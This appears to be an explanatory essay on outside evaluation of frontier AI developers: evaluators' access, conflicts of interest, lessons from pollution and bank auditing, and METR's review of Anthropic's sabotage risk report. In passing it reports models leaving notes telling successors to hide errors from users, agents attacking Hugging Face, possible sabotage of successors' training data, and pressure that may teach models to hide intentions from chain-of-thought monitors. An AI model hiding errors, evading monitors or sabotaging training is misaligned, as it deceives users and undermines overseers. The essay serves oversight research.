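Training records can help explain why a model misbehaves. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users. An evaluator who sees such a note in a log knows that something went wrong. If she can also see the rewards the model received, she can check whether training rewarded it for hiding mistakes. That would suggest that the next model will learn to do the same.

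Apollo will be able to study relevant code and datasets, the results of training runs with their rewards and available reasoning, and intermediate checkpoints. METR would like broader access. It said in October, according to Mother Jones, that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. They could then run their own experiments instead of relying on those the company chose to run.

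Some experiments are too large for an outside group to repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. It asked outsiders to review this work over several weeks. They saw test records and details of the method, and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and explained why it rejected others. A review like this can catch a bad method, but the reviewers depend on the company's records being complete.

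Training code is also among the things a developer least wants to share. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture (their basic design) from METR because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share this information, after internal approval, when it really matters to an assessment. An evaluator should ask for a similar exception whenever a developer excludes a whole category of information.

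### Documents, messages and conversations

Much of what an evaluator needs to know about a company's procedures is found only in its internal files or known only to its staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents had the advantage that Anthropic had not written them for METR. Anthropic could prepare its written answers carefully and correct them. In an interview, a reviewer can follow up on an answer that doesn't make sense.

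Internal messages can reveal disagreements missing from formal documents. Staff might write in a safety case that they investigated an alarming test result, while messages from that week show that two of them thought the investigation was too short. But messages also contain private conversations, and employees who know that outsiders read a channel may raise their doubts elsewhere. A company could open only the channels where staff discuss incidents and model testing. Evaluators would miss some information but would probably still see most of what bears on safety.

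Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". This works best when the evaluator chooses whom to talk to. Apollo can suggest names at OpenAI, but OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

That rule is hardest on employees with the most to say. Someone who thinks her manager is ignoring a danger can't discuss it with Apollo in depth without the company first finding out that she wants to, so she may reasonably decide to stay quiet. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help if employees could also request interviews themselves.

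### Time

Reports of shortened testing go back to at least April 2025, when the *Financial Times* wrote that OpenAI had cut testing time for its most powerful models from months to days. METR said that month that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

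METR's remark about higher scores explains why short tests can be misleading. Evaluators need time to find the instructions and tools that bring out a model's full ability, so a hurried evaluator tends to underestimate the model, which makes it look safer. Reports from short tests should describe the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

Wide access doesn't remove this problem, because somebody has to read the material. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, investigated OpenAI. They initially had two days on site, and further invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.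 An agreement that promises thousands of pages should also specify how many people will read them and when the company must decide.

### AI Assurance Levels

People who hear that a developer has had an outside audit need a way to tell how thorough it was. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Audits at higher levels require deeper access and more time, and rely less on what the company says about itself.

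Level 1 is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, similar to the outside testing developers already used when the paper came out. At level 4, auditors continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues thought an international treaty on AI might need assurance that strong. They recommended level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

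The scale is a proposal, and no regulator has to use it. It still helps clarify how far the evaluator has to trust the company, which the phrase "employee-like access" leaves open. An evaluator with an employee's laptop can read a great deal but can still be deceived, as an employee can. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's 2026 arrangement comes close to level 4, because in both the company controls the systems that hold the evidence.

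### From the September pledges to two agreements

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. The first step in his plan was embedded evaluators. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also take in evaluators and give them "employee-like access" to its systems. Neither pledge settled what evaluators' access would mean in practice.

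Anthropic gave some detail six days later, when it announced its partnership with Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). One condition was that OpenAI and the assessors agree on scope and access before testing starts. Employees don't usually negotiate their access one question at a time, so OpenAI was already describing something narrower than Altman had promised.

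The agreements that followed differ most in their starting point. Anthropic gave METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, then listed exceptions. OpenAI started with a question for each assessor and granted the access it thought the question required.

| | Anthropic, 15 October 2026 | OpenAI, 16 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; others have more limited access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
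| Basis of access | Roughly equal to the company's own risk assessment teams | A separate scope for each assessor |
| Models and training | Internal systems, but not model architecture | Apollo: selected models, checkpoints and training data. METR: checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: pre-approved models and safety documents. Goodfire: the inner workings of models during training |
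| Staff | Encouraged to share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on the same risks | Pre-approved contacts for Apollo and Transluce |
| Internal messages | Not among the exclusions that Reuters listed | No access to internal Slack, the company's messaging system, according to Von Arx |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | From Apollo: information that is technically infeasible to provide, a security risk or protected intellectual property |

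The difference matters when an evaluator finds something unexpected. If METR's staff at Anthropic notice that a failure in one training run resembles an incident in another, they can usually look up that incident. At OpenAI, METR's alignment assessment covers a single run, so METR would probably have to ask for more access first. OpenAI has procedures for revising an assessment's scope and settling disputes, but assessors still have to explain what they are looking for to the company they are investigating.

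Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, Reuters reported. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The third adds employee-like access, which METR has but most of Anthropic's evaluators do not. SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access once the current review is finished. When a developer says that embedded evaluators have examined its models, it is worth finding out which tier they were in.

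An evaluation with a narrow scope can still be useful. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around specific safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. Apollo is testing such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. A precise claim is easier to prove wrong than a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously. But a developer may offer only the claims it expects to hold up under testing, so the evaluator should be able to add its own.

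### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Critics say OpenAI's pilot falls well short of what Altman promised. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers and had no access to Slack. Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable, according to thezvi. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

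OpenAI answered that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It said it expected to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about what they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

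The point about standards is true, and Anthropic had also made it in September, but it does little to answer the critics. Altman had himself offered a standard by comparing evaluators with employees, and OpenAI knows what its employees can see. A month earlier, Anthropic had shown that a developer could choose a specific group of staff, give evaluators roughly the same access, and publish the exceptions.

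OpenAI's better defence is the access it gave the assessors. Apollo can examine training records and unreleased checkpoints, which few outsiders could see before 2026, and OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from it just because it was unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. He pointed out that OpenAI had linked the pilot to the White House accord without mentioning the earlier, stronger pledge, and he hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

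When the first assessments end, it will be clearer whether OpenAI's limited pilot is a first step toward wider access. An assessor that wants wider access should ask now for a date to review the terms and a list of what OpenAI would need to see before widening them. Otherwise, OpenAI can keep describing each limited pilot as a first step indefinitely.

### Can six people cover a developer?

Even Anthropic's broader arrangement may be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.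 He expected METR's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design their own tests.

John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard. Both men were commenting from outside. Strand was pleased that a company had volunteered at all, while Krell was asking how much the public should trust the results.

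Auditors rarely read everything. Six people could not, as Krell says, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. If 5 per cent of a company's 2,000 incident records show that staff skipped a required check, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those records. If only two records are bad, the same sample has about a 6 per cent chance of including either. A small team can detect sloppy habits fairly well, but it could easily miss a single disaster unless an employee tells it where to look.

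The calculation holds only if the evaluators pick the records. If the company picks them, a clean sample is very weak evidence that the other records are clean. METR's six evaluators should also publish roughly how much they examined and what they left out, so that nobody mistakes a review of one part of Anthropic for a review of the whole company.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most people who study AI risks will never work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. They can test released models, but doing so may break the company's terms of service. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it, and her account may then look much like the account of someone who wants to make one.

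In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that some researchers were afraid to do safety tests, or to publish the results, in case developers suspended their accounts or took legal action. They asked developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who test its products in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close their accounts for this testing.

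Some developers already had programmes that gave selected researchers access. Longpre and colleagues thought these were no substitute, because the company chose who took part and could favour people unlikely to embarrass it. They suggested a company could let an independent body, such as a university, decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Companies reasonably worry that a malicious user could claim to be doing research, but having an outside body check applicants in advance would address much of that concern.

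A researcher who finds a problem also needs somewhere to send it. Longpre and colleagues returned to this in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, in which they compared AI with software security, where companies have long invited strangers to report bugs and often pay for them. They proposed:

- a standard form for reporting flaws, so that a company can reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is
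- disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and give legal protection to the people who report them
- a shared system for passing reports to every company that might have the same flaw.

The shared system matters because a request that gets past one model's safeguards often works on models from other companies. A researcher who tells only one developer may leave the others exposed.

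Progress since then has been mostly voluntary. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting generative AI safety researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, published a safe harbour that developers can choose to adopt for good-faith AI research. Researchers still have to check, before they start, that each company's policy covers harmful answers as well as conventional security bugs.

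A safe harbour would not have helped anyone outside OpenAI discover the agents that attacked Hugging Face before they got out, because those agents were not available to the public. But uninvited researchers can still help embedded evaluators by reporting flaws in released models. An evaluator with access to internal test results can then find out whether the company already knew about them.

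## Keeping outside evaluators independent of the company

An evaluator with good access may still have reasons to go easy on the company. It may need the next contract, or its staff may hope for jobs there. Either can lead to capture, even without a bribe or a conscious decision. The table lists four routes to capture, with signs an outsider could look for.

| Route | How it works | Signs |
|---|---|---|
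| Money | The evaluator needs the company's fees, or other business from it | One company supplies much of its income, or the fee is too low to pay for proper work |
| Selection | The company decides who reviews it and whom to invite back | Results cluster just inside the safety limits, and critical evaluators lose later work |
| Staff and equity | Evaluators used to work for the company, own its shares or hope to join it | Reviewers have shares in the company, or take jobs there soon after a review |
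| Shared outlook | Evaluators work beside the company's staff and adopt their assumptions | Evaluators notice problems but stop pressing for answers |

These signs justify a closer look but don't prove capture, since an evaluator may stop pressing an issue because the company gave it a good answer.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors' pay and selection affect their independence comes from an experiment with factories in India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked for two years with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant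 and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

This system's rules included several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some measurements.

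The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and moved the other 233, which they had picked at random, to a new one:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
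4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very clean results would have. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely, which would leave about 6 per cent of readings false.

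Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Some auditing firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants in the new one. The false reports therefore came largely from the terms of the work, so finding more honest auditors would not have fixed the main problem. The Gujarat results suggest asking who appoints AI evaluators and what happens to them after an unfavorable report before asking whether particular evaluators are trustworthy, which is often what people argue about.

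Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee doesn't stop a plant from secretly paying for a good report. If plants can still choose their auditors, backchecks have less effect because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

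### How far the result applies to AI

AI developers choose their evaluators, much as the Gujarat plants chose their auditors. The experiment suggests that certificates and limits on repeat work won't make up for this, and that someone should check the evaluators. No one does so systematically at Anthropic or OpenAI.

Checking AI evaluators is harder, though. Two competent teams measuring the same waste water can expect similar answers, but AI tests are much less settled. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said they are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model is deceptive, both may be honest, so it would be hard to pay them for accuracy.

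Backchecks could still work for narrower tasks. A second evaluator could reread a random sample of the logs the first classified as harmless, or rerun some of its tests. Random sampling would work less well for major conclusions, because an AI evaluator may reach only a handful of them. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, there was about an 89 per cent chance that a backcheck would cover at least one. Apollo Research is testing four claims at OpenAI, and if it were wrong about one, a 20 per cent check would have only a one in five chance of covering that claim. It would be better to check all the main conclusions and randomly sample the many small judgements behind them.

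Gujarat also had enough audit firms, 42 in the first year, for the researchers to assign them to plants at random. Its regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Only a few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models, and none of them reports to an authority with comparable power over developers. More honest reports about AI would be useful, but developers might not respond to them as the dirtiest plants did.

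### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Research on credit ratings also suggests that business ties affect judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake.

Anthropic's partnership with Accenture raises this problem. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluations, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. They were already in business together. In December 2025 Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large organisations use its Claude models. Accenture planned to train 30,000 consultants to promote Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture is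 also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

Suppose Accenture's evaluators find that Claude agents often exceed their instructions when they work in offices. Accenture's consultants may be selling those agents to clients at the same time. The evaluators would know that their colleagues would prefer a softer report, even if nobody ordered them to write one.

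Anthropic says Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models. This is plausible, since consultants see failures that don't occur in a laboratory. Accenture is also large enough that it could survive losing Anthropic as a client, and it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. But the OpenAI partnership gives Accenture another reason to want businesses to feel comfortable using AI.

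Accountants have faced this conflict too. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. One case doesn't show how often this happens. American law now restricts the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit, but no such law applies to AI evaluators.

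On the day that Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes its minimum conditions. Evaluators should not:

- belong to the companies that develop the most advanced AI, or answer to them as owners or governors
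- have other significant commercial business with those companies
- accept payment or any other reward that depends on their findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition because of the joint business group. The letter does not forbid a developer from paying for an evaluation, so Anthropic's fee could be acceptable if it stayed the same whatever Accenture found. Gujarat shows why that condition should be interpreted broadly. Auditors there had a financial reason to give a plant a clean report even if their contract didn't pay more for one, because they knew the plant could hire somebody else the next year.

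A group of evaluators wrote the letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They would face less competition if developers ruled out large consulting firms. Their conditions are still sensible, and developers could apply them to these evaluators as well.

### METR and the limits of refusing payment

METR accepts donations but says it takes none from AI companies or their executives. It has roughly $71 million in funding commitments. An evaluator with that much funding can turn down bad terms from an AI company and still pay its staff.

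David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. The objection has some force, because a donor with a large stake in Anthropic could lose money if METR published a damaging report. METR's policy, as AFP describes it, covers companies and executives but doesn't mention investors. METR could answer part of the criticism by publishing its large donors' holdings in AI companies, so that readers could judge particular ties instead of arguing about its reputation.

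Even when evaluators refuse payment, the developer still chooses them. Suppose a developer works with five evaluators, two much stricter than the others, and invites back only the three lenient ones. The average review becomes more favorable, even though none of the five has changed its views or acted dishonestly. Readers can spot this only if they know which evaluators the company dropped or turned away, so evaluators should announce when a relationship ends and who ended it.

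A developer may benefit from an unpaid evaluator's reputation even when the evaluator does careful work. Tom's Guide reports that METR recently assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. METR studied whether the model could speed up AI research, and stated that its summary did not assess whether the model follows its intended goals. In 2024, METR worried that companies might use its work for safety-washing. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publicly correcting a company that exaggerates what the evaluator did.

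### Jobs, shares and takeover offers

People who can evaluate advanced AI models have often worked for the companies that make them. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees may still own shares, because they usually can't sell them until some time after leaving. Other evaluators may hope to join a company they are reviewing.

Owning shares in a developer can give an evaluator a large conflict of interest. An evaluator with $2 million of shares would lose $100,000 if her report reduced their value by 5 per cent. The conflict is greater before a stock market listing, when a safety scandal could lower the price at which former employees can finally sell. Reuters reports that major listings by AI companies could be coming.

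Goodfire's tie to OpenAI is a possible acquisition. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. Turning down that much money is evidence that Goodfire's leaders care about remaining separate. But OpenAI or another developer could make another offer. Goodfire's owners now know roughly what the company might be worth to a developer, and publishing a report that embarrasses OpenAI could reduce the chance of another offer.

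This is less worrying in one respect because Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems during training, and a company has little reason to want false answers from someone it has asked to debug its model. It would be a problem if OpenAI presented that work to the public as independent proof of safety.

A common reply to these complaints is that strict rules would leave nobody to do the evaluations. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and those who stay in universities often need corporate partnerships to get enough computing power. A rule against any past or present tie to a developer would exclude most of the people who understand the models, and the remaining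 evaluators might be easier for a company to mislead.

This is a good argument against banning everyone with a connection, but it doesn't justify every connection, because some are easier to give up than others. An evaluator who worked at OpenAI for three years can't change that, and the experience may help her know which documents to ask for. But she can disclose any shares she still holds and stay out of decisions that affect their price. Although METR can't find a team of experts who have never met anyone at Anthropic, Anthropic could choose an evaluator that doesn't run a joint business with it.

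### Working side by side

Embedded evaluators may lose their independence even if they gain nothing from the company, because they eat lunch with its staff, learn its vocabulary and see how hard everyone is working. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, whose history shows this risk.

David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, told the Senate that the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York invited him to study systemic risk in the late spring of 2009 (Beim, 2014). The New York Fed supervises many of the largest American banks, and Beim's report examined why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. A number of people believed that the supervisors had been too deferential to banks and so less aggressive in finding problems and following them up.

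One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote and refused when senior Fed officers asked him to remove it. "They were embarrassed," he said in an interview for PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed secret recordings and a culture clash* (2014).

The examiners worked for the Fed, and the banks didn't choose them, so pooled funding and independent appointment would not have solved the problem that Beim described. Duflo and colleagues mention an older argument by psychologists that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat experiment is only limited evidence on whether better incentives would prevent this. They did make the auditors more honest, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, far less time than an embedded evaluator spends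 with a company.

Beim's evidence is limited to what people inside one institution thought after a disaster, when they had good reason to look for explanations. He didn't measure how many problems examiners would have caught if they had kept more distance. The remark about three weeks is one person's impression, but if it is even roughly right, Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for its staff to start seeing things as OpenAI does.

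Reforms may not last. In 2014, *Senate Hearing 113-570* opened with a complaint that the New York Fed seemed to be back to "business as usual", after former employees came forward with troubling reports about its examination teams. A politician made this charge, and the Fed would have disputed it, but the issue was still being argued five years after Beim's report.

Beim also found that the Fed's culture was too averse to risk. An examiner who wants to challenge a bank needs a boss who will support her. Similarly, an evaluator's managers should expect some disputes with the developer and worry if they never hear of any.

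Evaluators can check whether they have come to share the company's outlook by logging every concern, the company's answer, and whether they verified that answer independently. If they close two out of ten concerns on the company's word alone in the first month and seven out of ten in the fourth, the company may have earned their trust, or they may have stopped checking. A colleague who has never worked inside the company could review some of the closed concerns to find out which is true.

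Rotating staff would also help, but new evaluators need time to learn where everything is. Before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to rotate their auditors, but Congress left that requirement out of the law. Replacing two people in a six-person AI evaluation team every few months would preserve most of the team's knowledge while regularly bringing in people who still find the company's habits strange.

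### Cooling-off periods and conflict registers

A cooling-off period is a wait between working for a company and overseeing it, or the reverse. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. An AI evaluator could agree that its staff will wait a year before reviewing a former employer or taking a job at a company they have reviewed.

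The second promise matters more when an evaluator is deciding what to write, because she has less reason to please the company if it can't hire her soon. But a small non-profit may struggle to recruit people who would have to give up much better pay elsewhere. Limiting the ban to the company they reviewed would leave them free to work for its competitors. During the first wait, a former employee could still explain how the company's systems work, as long as someone else directs the review and signs the conclusions.

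Unsold shares need a separate rule because a person may hold them long after the year is over. The simplest rule is that nobody leads a review of a company whose shares they own.

A conflict register is a public list of an evaluator's ties to the companies it reviews. OpenAI has said that assessors should disclose their conflicts, according to Reuters. A useful register would include:

- fees, free services and any other business between the two organisations
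- donors with large investments in AI developers
- shares that staff and board members own, at least in broad bands of value
- previous jobs at the company and current talks about new ones
- takeover offers and serious discussions about them.

The last item would have covered the reported interest in Goodfire, which became public through a news report. The register should also say what the evaluator did about each conflict. Readers told only that the head of a review owns shares in the company can't work out how much to discount her conclusions. A statement that she took no part in the final decision would be more useful to them.

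### Pooled funding

Anthropic agrees that its arrangement with Accenture is not ideal. According to AFP, it said the work was too urgent to wait, but that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". In a pooled system, several developers would pay into a fund, and people independent of them would decide which evaluations to pay for.

Pooled funding makes evaluators less dependent on any one company. If five developers contribute equally and one leaves in anger, the fund loses 20 per cent of its income, whereas an evaluator with one paying client could lose all of its income. Barring evaluators from working at two developers at once would make them more dependent on a single company unless they had another source of funding.

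Koivula and Tlaie describe an early example of businesses jointly paying for inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, part of a system that now inspects cars and medical devices. Because the association insured the boilers, it had a financial reason to inspect them carefully. AI developers that only paid into a fund would not share the cost of each other's accidents, so they might prefer a fund that supported lenient evaluations. The fund's rules should therefore fix contributions for several years and keep developers out of decisions about particular evaluators.

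Government funding would remove the companies' influence over payment but add a political risk. Hatheway reports that industry sources told the *New York Times* that US CAISI, the government's testing body, had been "sidelined". A government that wants its own AI companies to win may be reluctant to fund evaluations that could reflect badly on them. Using several funders is probably safer than looking for a perfect one.

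Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. Until there is a funding pool, an evaluator that has to take a developer's money can at least ask for full payment in advance. Duflo and colleagues note that a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies required upfront payment. A company that has already paid can't threaten to withhold the fee when it dislikes a draft, though it can still refuse to hire the evaluator again.

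### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

Taking the choice away from the company would remedy that last problem. Longpre and colleagues proposed independent vetting that would do this for researchers who test released models, and the same request appeared in an open letter in March 2024, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024).

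An independent body could keep a list of organisations qualified to provide embedded evaluators and choose one for each review. If states begin to register auditors, their registers could supply the list. The developer could object to a candidate for a specific reason, such as poor security or an undisclosed tie to a competitor, and the body would decide whether the objection was fair. If two or more candidates remained, the body could pick one at random. Even with only two, this would stop the developer from rewarding the more lenient one.

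It is harder to say who should run this body. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, knows the field, but a staff member of Transluce chairs it, and evaluators shouldn't hand out work to each other. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whose company has a large interest in AI, has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. The danger is real, because developers could influence every appointment by capturing just one organisation. The body should publish its reasons for each choice, and its members should follow the same rules on jobs and shares as the evaluators.

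Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt part of this now. They would still choose their evaluators, but they could give each one a fixed two-year term and promise not to end it early because of what the evaluator publishes.

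## Reviewing the company's safety claims and getting it to act

Even an evaluator with good access and no conflicts of interest has an effect only if it finds something worth changing and somebody inside the company changes it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a useful example because METR published its objections and described many of the company's replies.

A review of this kind usually goes through six steps:

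1. The internal safety team writes a risk report.
2. Other employees criticise the draft. When Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, made the company's case for two of its models, two more colleagues wrote an internal review.
3. The evaluator reads a version without redactions, asks questions, and checks whether the evidence supports each claim.
4. The evaluator sends the company a draft review with objections and recommendations.
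5. Someone at the company accepts or refuses them. The safety team can probably rewrite a paragraph on its own authority, but a new safeguard may cost money or delay a release, so executives may have to agree.
6. The evaluator updates its review and publishes it, if the agreement allows.

METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on one of the claims but does not change the conclusion, and a critical issue is serious enough to threaten the conclusion.

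A review might lead a company to delay a release or add a safeguard. It might also strengthen the internal safety team by giving it evidence or support it lacked. Often the company just corrects its report. That helps the people who rely on the report, including the board, but the model is as dangerous as before.

### October 2025: a wrong answer about training

The pilot report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might quietly poison the training data of its successors. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. It sent METR a draft on 20 August 2025, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on 28 October.

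METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability and that training had not penalised it for writing about deception in its chain of thought. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR also asked the company to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

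Anthropic first answered that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep the intentions and stop writing them down. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information about the problem when it released another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

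This documented effect is important because a question from outside led the company to discover that it had been wrong about its own training. METR had also proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind, and found it promising that the company had suggested steps towards this for future models. Later models were plausibly easier to monitor as a result, but the company's suggestion does not prove that it changed the training.

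METR also wanted to compare the written answers with what employees believed, so it asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. If one in five relevant employees had known of a false answer, a single random interview would have had a 20 per cent chance of reaching one of them, and eight interviews would have had an 83 per cent chance.

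METR could not check everything else either. It asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, and Anthropic replied that it had received no relevant complaints. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points and that its methods would not stop a developer from gaming the review.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with at least 11 of the original 23. METR still thought that Opus 4 might act on harmful goals by something like instinct, without any reasoning for a monitor to catch. It considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited, and agreed that the risk was low. Both models were already public, so the review came too late to affect their release.

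### March 2026: "very low but not negligible"

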